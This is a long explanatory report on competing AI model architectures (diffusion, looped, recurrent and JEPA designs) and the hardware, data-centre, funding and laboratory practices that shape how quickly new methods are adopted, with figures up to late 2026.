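Google showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. By Google's own figures, it wrote 1,479 tokens per second after a 0.84-second delay. It nearly matched the company's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on a basic programming test (89.6 against 90.2 percent) but was far behind on GPQA Diamond's science questions (40.4 against 56.5 percent). The American start-up Inception reported 1,109 tokens per second on Nvidia H100 chips for its fastest Mercury programming model that year. Mercury 2 followed in February 2026, adding reasoning and running at about 1,000 tokens per second on newer chips.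 Inception compared it mainly with rivals' small, fast models.

Researchers at Renmin University and Ant Group published LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2025. They reported that it scored 65.9 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.4 percent for Llama 3 8B, which had trained on several times as many tokens. Ant Group then built a version with 100 billion parameters by converting an ordinary model, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5. The developers of LLaDA2.1, from February 2026, reported that it reached 892 tokens per second on one programming test.

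Diffusion models are also used to speed up text generation in larger models. Two models that Xiaomi released in September 2026, one with a trillion parameters, use a small diffusion model called DFlash to draft tokens for speculative decoding. The main model accepts or rejects the drafted tokens, so a drafting error slows generation slightly but does not lower the quality of the answer.

### Designs without a transformer

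In August 2026 the AI company Pathway published a paper on BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model that it calls "post-transformer". The model stores a task's rules and patterns in arrays of numbers that do not grow with the input, and refines its answer in internal loops before writing anything. Extra loops require more computation but no more memory. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that BDH-CQ scored almost 30 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, with up to two attempts at each. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost.

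Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, says he replicated the result. This makes the score credible, but it does not show that leaving out the transformer helped. According to MIT's Poggio Lab, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model reached 40.3 percent on the same benchmark with 27 million parameters, after training from scratch on roughly 1,000 examples. The company Fin describes a looped model built from ordinary transformer blocks that reached 44.6 percent with 7 million parameters. The test conditions may have differed, so the ranking is uncertain. All three models use looping, which may explain more of their success than any other feature.

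ARC-AGI-1 is also an old benchmark, on which OpenAI's o3 preview scored 75.7 percent in December 2024. BDH-CQ is a small network specialised for solving coloured-grid puzzles, which is very different from answering questions in many languages or repairing a large program. It is not yet a general language model, but Pathway plans to build one and to scale the design to 600 billion parameters, 4,000 times the size it has tested.

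Purely recurrent language models, which carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, have been tested more than looped models, which repeat calculations on the same token. Falcon Mamba and xLSTM, both with about 7 billion parameters, use no attention. But developers of larger models have preferred hybrids. The 550-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA released in June 2026, for example, has 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers. Recurrence has therefore reached large models in successors to the transformer that still use attention.

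### Changing what the network learns

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects less to the transformer's layers than to what language models learn from. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A generative model predicts missing words or pixels, including details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. A JEPA model first turns each part of a scene into an abstract list of numbers and then predicts one list from another:

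loss = distance between predictor(encoder(*x*)) and encoder(*y*)

Here *x* is the visible part and *y* is the missing part. The encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable and unimportant. But it could also give every input the same list, which would make the loss zero even though the encoder had learned nothing. To prevent this, developers commonly calculate the target list with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, or add a penalty if the lists vary too little.

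Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned in this way from more than a million hours of video, plus about 62 hours of robot recordings. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes how a robot using the model could then move objects it had not seen before. LeCun's start-up AMI Labs wants to extend such predictions to the consequences of actions, so that a system can plan by comparing predicted outcomes. So far this works only for fairly short, specific tasks. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, which shows that the training objective and the architecture can change separately.

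Jerry Tworek wants to change when a model learns. At OpenAI, he believed firmly in reinforcement learning, and in 2024 he thought it might lead to artificial general intelligence within a year. He has since left and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an account of an interview in the Chinese trade publication 机器之心, presents their views.

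Tworek argues that researchers design training tasks and tests from the same list of desired skills, so rising scores do not guarantee that a model can handle problems nobody anticipated. When it fails, people at the laboratory collect examples and train it again, so the laboratory does the learning rather than the model. He finds both ways of adapting a released model inadequate. The model can use new information in its context window, but that space is limited and the model loses the information when the session ends. Its owner can also fine-tune it, but this takes a lot of data and can damage older skills (catastrophic forgetting). Core Automation wants to build a better way of learning into the architecture.

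Tworek thinks reinforcement learning covers only part of learning from experience. A person learns to kick a ball by trying many times and correcting the aim, which resembles reinforcement learning. But they may learn mathematics by reading definitions and thinking about how they fit together, with no reward and few repetitions. Anil also objects to the limited depth of transformers. They have at most about a hundred layers, so they need long written chains of thought to reason further, which he regards as a patch for a weakness in the architecture. Looped models already address Anil's complaint but not Tworek's, because their weights also stay fixed after release.

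### Do the records of 2026 answer the critics?

LeCun has said that scaling language models will not by itself produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and expects research to matter more again, now with much bigger computers. Their strongest evidence is how much data current systems need. As Transformer notes, a teenager in Florida can get a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles. The comparison leaves out the roughly sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning to see and move. But LeCun could reply that this supports his view, since he wants machines to learn about the world in general before particular tasks.

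Those who keep scaling reply that their models keep getting better. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* gives OpenAI's figure of 98 percent for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The best model solved about 5 percent when Epoch AI introduced that tier in July 2025, although Epoch AI has since corrected the problem set. TechRadar reports that scores on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work with ordinary computer programs, rose from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 to 72.6 percent for Astra. According to the publication Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

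These results are strong evidence against the expectation that progress in mathematics or programming would have leveled off by now. They are weaker evidence against Tworek's criticism, because each test uses a model with fixed weights and starts afresh. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing it, since a model has to learn each game while playing. Astra's high scores in both harnesses show that a lot of learning can happen within one session. A test of Tworek's claim would have to run for weeks in a changing workplace and check whether the model kept its new skills without losing old ones. If Astra does loop, its records are also partly evidence for a modified transformer, so they cannot show how far the original design would have gone.

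### Is exploring too expensive?

As with backpropagation, the lack of a successful rival might mean that transformers are better, or that nobody has invested enough in the alternatives. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, warned that the second possibility becomes harder to rule out as a field unites around one design. They framed the problem as a choice between exploiting a method that works and exploring others that might work better. Exploring is always risky, but each decision to exploit also produces software, skills, intuitions and published results that make further exploitation easier and that researchers with a different method have to do without.

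Convolutional networks, the older standard in image recognition, became competitive with transformers on large image collections once researchers gave them some of the engineering improvements developed for newer designs. In metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two items are, a decade of apparent progress almost vanished after researchers accounted for the growth in computation. New methods had beaten old ones partly because nobody had tuned the old ones as carefully. Fishman and Hancox-Li cited both cases and concluded that the only way to know whether an alternative is better is to put a similar amount of time and energy into it.

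They also acknowledged that unification has benefits. Researchers can read papers from neighbouring fields and borrow their techniques, as with the fast spread of looping. Z.ai could add loops to a finished model at modest cost because so much else stayed the same. Pathway, which changed far more, has published results for a model about 5,000 times smaller than GLM-5.4. Their argument predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if small changes to a good design were more likely to succeed.

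Alternatives can raise money more easily than they could in 2022. AMI Labs announced in March 2026 that it had raised about $1.03 billion, and Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Investors will evidently pay for exploration, at least when famous researchers lead it. But by Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and development in 2025, about four times AMI's whole round. AMI's money also has to cover staff and the building of tools that Anthropic already has.

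The new funding therefore weakens the claim that nobody can afford to explore, but it is still far less than the equal investment that Fishman and Hancox-Li had in mind. It should at least make failures more informative. If BDH stops improving at 150 million parameters, the cause could be a lack of money or engineers. The joint-embedding approach itself is much more likely to be the problem if a company with a billion dollars and several years cannot get such models to plan better than language models do.

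## Accelerators and data centres: the layer with the longest lead times

Almost every method described so far ran on the same kind of chip, the accelerator. Most of OpenAI's rivals released their own reasoning models within months of its first, but a new chip takes years to design, and a data centre for the largest models can take years to build. The chips also affect the layers above them, because researchers mostly pursue ideas that existing hardware runs well.

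### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced its title as a term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its earliest example of an idea that lost is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, which in theory could perform any type of calculation. Babbage never built it, partly because he could not make precise enough parts. Engineers had to rediscover ideas such as the stored program a century later.

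Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which they had invented several times since 1963. But ordinary processors fetched data from memory through a single narrow channel, which made them slow at matrix multiplication, so networks with many layers were impractical to train. Most of the specialised machines of the 1980s did not help, because their designers had built them for logic programming, which suited the symbolic AI of the time.

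The solution came from graphics chips (GPUs), which engineers had developed for games and animation. In the 2000s researchers found that these chips also multiplied matrices well. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and a paper from a year later in which two cores and four GPUs did the same task.

This history shows that unsuitable hardware can delay a good idea for decades, but neural networks also lacked the large labelled image collections that appeared around 2010. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Her more recent example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017 with some unusual operations. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, so finding out how good they could become took a lot of computing time.

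### Why matrix multiplication suits transformers

An accelerator calculates much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory, so it works best when it uses each number many times. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*n*³ operations on 3*n*² numbers, counting both inputs and the result:

operations per number = 2*n*³ ÷ 3*n*² = 2*n* ÷ 3

If *n* is 4,096, the chip does about 2,700 operations for every number it moves. Adding the same two matrices takes one operation for every three numbers it moves, so the chip would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

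Most of a transformer's computation is large matrix multiplication. During training the whole text is available in advance, so the chip can multiply a matrix of thousands of tokens by a matrix of weights. An LSTM, the older kind of language network, has to finish one token before it starts the next, so it performs many smaller multiplications in sequence. Transformers therefore had an advantage on GPUs regardless of how well either design handles language.

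*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) argues that the economics of GPUs made the transformer the easiest choice, and that the field then mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. The arithmetic supports the claim that transformers were convenient. But Seol argues that other designs would be better largely by analogy with the varied structure of the brain, which is weak evidence about software. Convenience is also probably not the full explanation, because transformers replaced convolutional networks in much of image recognition even though GPUs run those very well too.

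When a model generates text for one user, it multiplies each weight matrix by a single list of numbers, so it does only about two operations for each weight it reads from memory. Serving 100 users at once raises this to about 200. The long answers of reasoning models have therefore made memory speed more important to chip designers. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) calls it the most important factor in inference performance, and the company doubled it between two generations of its own chips.

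### How long chips and buildings take

Hooker put the cost of developing a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million and the time at two to three years. A chip is worth making only if people will need it for more than three years. Designers therefore have to guess well in advance what models will look like. According to Meta, a chip often reaches production two years after its designers made their forecasts, by which time models may have changed substantially.

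Companies are trying to shorten this lead time. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, and said that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of the year. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Broadcom to co-develop 10GW of custom AI chips* reported in October 2025 that the two companies had already been working together for more than 18 months. The first deployment would therefore come about two and a half years after that work began, which is close to Hooker's range.

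Meta (2026) says that the industry typically launches a new AI chip every one to two years and that Meta can release one every six months or less. It builds each chip from chiplets, smaller pieces of silicon that engineers can upgrade separately. Three successive chips also fit the same racks and network. More frequent releases shorten a new idea's wait for the next release, although each chip may still take more than six months to design.

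Buildings and electricity can take even longer. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of a data centre in most American markets, but an average wait of four years for power. Epoch AI normally counts a site as operating 150 days after the roof is finished, to allow for installing racks and networks. *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, 2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale sites Epoch AI follows take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build. The fastest builders presumably avoid part of the wait for the grid, for example by generating electricity on site.

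### Large units and large commitments

Large size is one of Collingridge's signs of inflexibility, and these sites are very large. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene site had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About 80 percent of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three sites is uncertain.

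Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. But this growth adds more of one kind of equipment, so it is little evidence of how easily anyone could change to another kind.

Four companies pay for much of the construction. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compared their capital spending plans for 2026 at three points in the year:

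| Company | January (billions of dollars) | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range for October. The totals include spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Microsoft lowered its figure because other companies delivered capacity late, so even a company with the money cannot always buy computing power when it wants it.

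Some commitments run for years, such as OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own accelerators, with completion planned for the end of 2029. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would cost about $440 billion. Costs vary between projects, and Epoch AI (2026) estimates $58 billion for Colossus 2 at its full size of 1,531 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt.

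Investors can still slow construction. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that the four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Of fund managers surveyed in November, 52 percent expected at least one large AI infrastructure company to announce a spending cut within six months. A cut would stop future projects but would not recover the money already spent.

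However, these sites are more adaptable than a nuclear power station. About $30 billion of Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt is for computing hardware, which an owner can replace while keeping the building and the power supply. Sites can also change users. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which xAI built to train its Grok models. Anthropic could use a competitor's data centre because both companies' models run on general-purpose accelerators.

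### New details inside the same kind of chip

The basic type of chip has hardly changed since researchers adopted GPUs, but details such as the number format change with almost every generation. Training largely moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers, and the newest chips also handle 4-bit numbers.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, too few for a whole network, so each block of 32 numbers has its own scale in the MX formats, which several chip makers share. If a block's scale is 1/128, the chip can store a weight of 0.024 as 3, which stands for 3 ÷ 128, or about 0.0234. The scale takes 8 bits per block, so each number needs 4.25 bits on average and V3 would fit in about 356 gigabytes, down from 671 at 8 bits.

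The gain in speed from using smaller number formats depends on the chip's circuits. Meta's MTIA 450, which it plans to deploy widely in early 2027, does six times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Meta also says computing speed rises 25-fold from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500. Part of that gain comes from the change in format, because Meta counts 8-bit operations on the older chip and 4-bit operations on the newer one.

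Hooker predicted some of this in 2020. She noted that chips did not yet support compression methods that store weights at different levels of precision, and expected later generations to support them. She regarded such changes as safe for chip makers because researchers agreed they would be useful.

Designers have also linked more chips closely together. Meta connects 72 MTIA 400 chips in one rack so that they can exchange data quickly. The fast links suit mixture-of-experts models, where communication between chips can take as long as computation. DeepSeek had to spread each of V3's expert layers over 64 chips in eight servers, but one of Meta's racks could hold that many chips.

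Other changes target particular parts of current models. Meta increased 4-bit speed in the MTIA 450 by 75 percent to make expert layers faster. It also added circuits for softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. Linear attention usually doesn't use softmax, so these circuits would help standard attention more. The chip can still run other designs, but developers have another small reason to keep the current design.

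### Changing the vendor

A laboratory can leave its chip supplier without giving up accelerators. Google used its own TPUs to train GShard in 2020 and later its Gemini models. Anthropic uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The New Carlisle site, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's ranking, runs on Trainium rather than Nvidia's accelerators.

A company that uses several kinds of chip has to maintain software for each. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that some of Claude's answers had become worse partly because of a bug in the TPU compiler, which translates programs into instructions for those chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable next token when Claude was generating text.

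Chinese companies have a stronger reason to switch because American export controls limit which Nvidia chips they can buy. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes several successes. Baidu trained its Qianfan-VL models on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips. Z.ai and China Telecom announced that they had trained GLM-Image and TeleChat3 entirely on Chinese chips. Ant Group came close to the performance of Nvidia's H800 with its Ling models, and cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens by about 20 percent.

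These accounts come mainly from the companies themselves, which have little reason to publicise failed runs. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a successful run, and went back to Nvidia chips for training, though it still wanted to use Ascend for inference.

Inference is easier than training to move to different chips. Running a finished model needs no backward pass, and a chip failure interrupts some answers instead of a training run on thousands of chips. Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's chips both supported DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the day of its release. American companies have also begun with inference. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip for inference and was still testing samples in June 2026. Meta already trains recommendation systems on its own chips, but plans to use the next three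 generations mainly for running generative models.

A vendor also has to make enough chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 112,000 Ascend chips, with the combined computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, this is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. A Chinese laboratory could solve every software problem and still have far less computing capacity than its American competitors.

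### Software as a switching cost

Much of the work of switching from Nvidia to another company's chips is in software. Programmers have spent almost two decades writing kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation, in Nvidia's CUDA system. CUDA kernels do not run directly on other companies' chips, and the fastest ones rely on details of the chip, such as how much memory sits close to each processing unit. A company that switches has to replace these kernels and then tune the new ones. Hooker points out that chips also differ in which operations their software supports.

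Computing history suggests that compatibility with existing software strongly affects whether new hardware succeeds. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) describes IBM's System/360, which gave computers of different power a common set of instructions, so customers could keep their programs when they changed machines. A later processor design, EPIC, needed both new instructions and much better compilers than existed at the time. Customers had a great deal of software for existing processors, and EPIC failed commercially.

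For AI, the nearest thing to a common set of instructions is PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks. A model reaches one of Meta's chips in four steps:

1. A developer describes the model in PyTorch without naming a chip.
2. A compiler records the operations and combines some of them to reduce memory traffic.
3. It generates kernels in Triton, a language that can serve more than one kind of chip.
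4. Further compilers translate these kernels into instructions for Meta's hardware.

Meta says it can run the same production models on GPUs and on its own chips without rewriting them. But its engineers had to adapt the compilers, write special kernels for attention, and build a communication library and debugging tools. Switching chips still takes work, but compilers let a chip maker do most of it once instead of leaving every model developer to do it separately. Meta is an unusually favourable case, because PyTorch originated there and the company makes its chips for its own use.

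AI systems may further reduce the work of leaving a vendor. Meta has built two, TritorX and KernelEvolve, to write kernels automatically. The task suits language models because a computer can check whether a kernel gives the right result and measure how fast it runs. Programming problems suit reinforcement learning for the same reason. Meta's announcement does not include the hours of work saved or a comparison with the best human-written kernels. Leaving a vendor is probably getting easier, but this is not enough evidence to tell how quickly.

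### Betting for and against today's designs

A few companies give up flexibility on purpose. The American start-up Etched designed a chip that runs only transformers, so it can leave out circuits that other networks would need. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, goes further and builds the weights of one particular model into the chip. This avoids most fetching of weights from memory, but a substantially different model needs a new chip.

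Companies that build such chips are betting that the designs they support will last. For Etched, much depends on how many variants of the transformer its circuits can run. Looped models such as GLM-5.4 should cause few problems because they repeat ordinary layers. But most of Kimi K3's attention layers use linear attention, which would need quite different operations. A company that began designing a chip around standard attention in early 2024 would have received it around the time flagship models were starting to use such hybrids.

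Taalas's approach works only if an individual model stays useful, which is a harder condition to meet. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 after 100 days, less time than most companies need to manufacture a chip. A fixed model could still make sense for a routine job it does well enough, such as sorting messages, if the chip runs it much more cheaply. It is a poor fit for customers who always want the best available model.

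A start-up can usually afford only one chip design at a time. Meta buys from several suppliers and also builds its own chips because it believes no single chip can meet all its needs.

Other researchers are betting that today's digital accelerators will not remain the best choice. Analogue chips can store a weight as an electrical property of a circuit, so that the current passing through it is the product of the weight and the input. Joining the wires adds the products. This replaces digital arithmetic but keeps matrix multiplication, so an analogue chip could in principle run a transformer. Neuromorphic chips depart further from the current approach. They imitate nerve cells more closely and usually communicate through brief pulses, which suits networks that are mostly inactive at any moment.

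Hooker lists both among the research directions that are hard to fund because they have no immediate commercial use. Hardware based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop. In 2018 DARPA, the American defence research agency, committed $1.5 billion to a programme for new electronics. The five companies in the PYMNTS review now spend about $2.5 billion on property and equipment every day. The comparison is rough because research costs less than construction, but it shows how much more money supports the established kind of chip.

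### Cheap changes, but a narrower choice

General-purpose accelerators are one reason the layers above them changed so easily. Developers could try new attention designs, optimisers, training stages and even evolution strategies on chips they already had. If each method had needed its own chip, Z.ai could not have adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention in four and a half months.

But many of the successful methods also had to fit the chips. Muon relies on matrix multiplication, and MiniMax's sparse attention reads tokens in blocks because that suits the hardware. Yazdanbakhsh describes the hardware lottery as double-edged because it speeds up work on ideas that suit existing machines and can delay other ideas.

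How much the hardware holds back a new method depends on the method. MiniMax dropped linear attention partly because the software for it was inefficient, but Alibaba put a version of linear attention into a flagship model within months. If programmers can express a method mainly as matrix multiplications, the chips seem to put it at a disadvantage that a good enough idea can overcome. Methods that need very different operations, as capsule networks did, may be so hard to run efficiently that nobody tests them at scale.

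Yazdanbakhsh's remedy is hardware that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Hooker also mentions such chips, but notes that programming even simple algorithms on them is slow and painful. She wants cheaper ways to test an algorithm on several kinds of hardware, which would at least help researchers tell a bad idea from one that merely runs badly on a GPU.

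## How laboratories switch methods quickly

General-purpose chips let a laboratory try a new method without buying new equipment. Someone still has to find the method, check that it works in a large model and fit it into a product. Laboratories can do this within months, partly because of how they divide their computing power and schedule their models, and partly because they learn a lot from each other.

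### Room for experiments

Before the final training run that produces a released model, researchers run experiments, generate training data and train models that the company never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divided their spending on computation for research and development.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Left for everything else |
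|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They did not disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the size of each run:

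cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia H800 chips, which can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips achieve 25 percent of that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.12 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The true values are uncertain, so they used ranges of roughly 15 to 35 percent of peak speed for pretraining and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which put the cost of the same run between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

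MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training might have cost $5 million or $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, but this is too low because the total still includes research on them. Z.ai's total leaves out research on hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 percent. The article also gives two ranges for how efficiently chips run reinforcement learning. Still, for final runs to reach half of spending, they would have to cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax and more than five times the estimate at OpenAI.

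Some of the remaining money pays for trying new methods, and some pays for generating data or for chips that sit idle between experiments or run jobs that fail. But a laboratory with this much computation outside its final runs can quickly use more of it to follow up a promising result.

### Small tests before large runs

Most experiments are far smaller than the final run. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 took about 27,500 times as much, so 275 such tests would use about 1 percent of its training compute. A developer can reject many bad ideas with that much compute. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says such experiments are essential before a long pretraining run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

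Noam Shazeer, who worked on the original transformer and several of the mixture-of-experts papers, has said that in small-scale research, a researcher ideally has an idea in the morning, writes the code that day and soon sees the first results. ITBear's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* contrasts this with training at full scale. A change that helps a small model may not help the largest one, and several changes that work separately may not work together. At the largest scale there is only one run, so researchers have to judge which of its many changes helped and which hurt.

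MiniMax's linear-attention hybrid matched full attention on the usual tests but proved worse at multi-hop reasoning in a larger model. Small tests therefore reduce the risk of a switch but do not remove it. They are most useful for changes whose benefits appear early, such as a better optimiser. A method that helps only very large models could fail every small test.

### Short generations and shared chips

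A method that passes its tests still has to wait for a model that can use it. If a laboratory releases a model every six months and a method becomes ready at a random time, the average wait is three months. If the laboratory released a model every four years, the average wait would be two years.

How long a change takes also depends on what is being changed. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the team training o1 already knew it wanted the model to use tools while reasoning. Tool use was difficult to implement and arrived with o3, seven months after o1-preview. A much larger pretraining run needs a new data centre, which takes years to build. In the meantime, laboratories can repeat pretraining at a similar size with an improved architecture, but they must also repeat all the reasoning training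 that follows.

Laboratories can move the same accelerators between pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving customers, so they can change priorities without waiting for new chips. But these uses compete for the same supply. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. By one estimate, inference uses 44 percent of OpenAI's computation. On those figures, OpenAI would have had 280,000 chips for all research and training, and the run would have left at most 80,000 of them for other projects. Improving a smaller model through reinforcement learning was much easier to fit in.

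OpenAI has since dropped whole products to free computing power. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman said the company had given up video generation because it did not have enough computing power even for its two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can do difficult tasks for its user. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reported in August 2026 that the company was also winding down its Atlas browser.

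### Inside OpenAI's o1 project

Rivals released reasoning models within months of o1-preview, but OpenAI had been working on reasoning for years. In about 2021, one of its models scored 55 percent on a set of school maths problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60. In Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalls "jumping up and down" at the result. McGrew says serious development of reasoning began the same year, after the founders of Anthropic had left.

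Three members of the o1 team described what followed in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models at mathematics, and his colleagues had built several specialised systems for it. Brown had worked on poker programs, which play much better when they have more time to calculate, and he wanted language models to benefit in the same way. Much of the early research failed, but Brown says OpenAI's leaders were convinced something in this direction had to work and kept funding it.

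The team wanted a model that could detect its own mistakes and try another approach. After many discussions, they tried letting a model think for longer, at least as a baseline. The model, trained with reinforcement learning, scored higher on mathematics tests than any of the specialised systems. The researchers read its chains of thought and found places where it stopped, wrote that a step was wrong and went back. Lightman had doubted that a model which predicts one token at a time would ever do this, and the result convinced him that it could.

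Building o1 took engineering as well as a good idea. Lightman says that many of the problems OpenAI solves are engineering problems, which might once have surprised academic researchers who joined the company. OpenAI's list of contributors supports this. Excluding the safety teams, it names 21 foundational contributors to the reasoning research, 7 leaders, 47 core contributors and more than 90 others. The released model was therefore the work of a large group, though the popular picture of a small team may fit the early experiments.

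Later projects could start from this larger group's work. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* introduces three researchers as the team behind it. One of them, Alex Wei, said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* that they had made a "mad dash" in the last few months before the competition.

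Counting from 2021, OpenAI took about three years to produce o1-preview. Its rivals followed with a median lag of 158 days, but that figure leaves out the years when nobody knew whether the method would work. The accounts also come from people whose project succeeded, and Sequoia has invested in OpenAI. Researchers on the failed projects might describe the leaders' patience differently.

### How methods reach rivals

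Methods spread between laboratories most visibly through published papers and open weights. Papers can explain an algorithm in enough detail for another laboratory to rebuild it, and weights let outsiders test the result or train it further. Much of what a laboratory needs to know is harder to write down, such as which experiments to run first or what a failing training run looks like, but people take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

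McGrew gives the example of two people at OpenAI who, before Anthropic's founders left in 2021, worked together on a model that could operate a computer. One went to Anthropic, which later released such a feature, and the other stayed and developed OpenAI's version, Operator. The two companies had the idea at the same time because they had recently been one company.

Liam Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer wrote *Switch Transformers* at Google. Fedus and Zoph are also listed as contributors to OpenAI's o1. Google brought Shazeer back in 2024 through a deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, with his start-up, Character.AI. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving to join OpenAI. The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, a Reuters report, includes his announcement and a statement from Google thanking him, so the move is well established, though his leaving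 date was not clear at the time. His new job, head of architecture research, comes from a post by Chen that ITBear reported.

*Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that John Jumper, known for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in the same week. These moves show how freely senior researchers can change employers. They do not show which methods the researchers took with them, and confidentiality agreements usually bind former employees. But a researcher can honor such an agreement and still avoid an approach he knows will fail.

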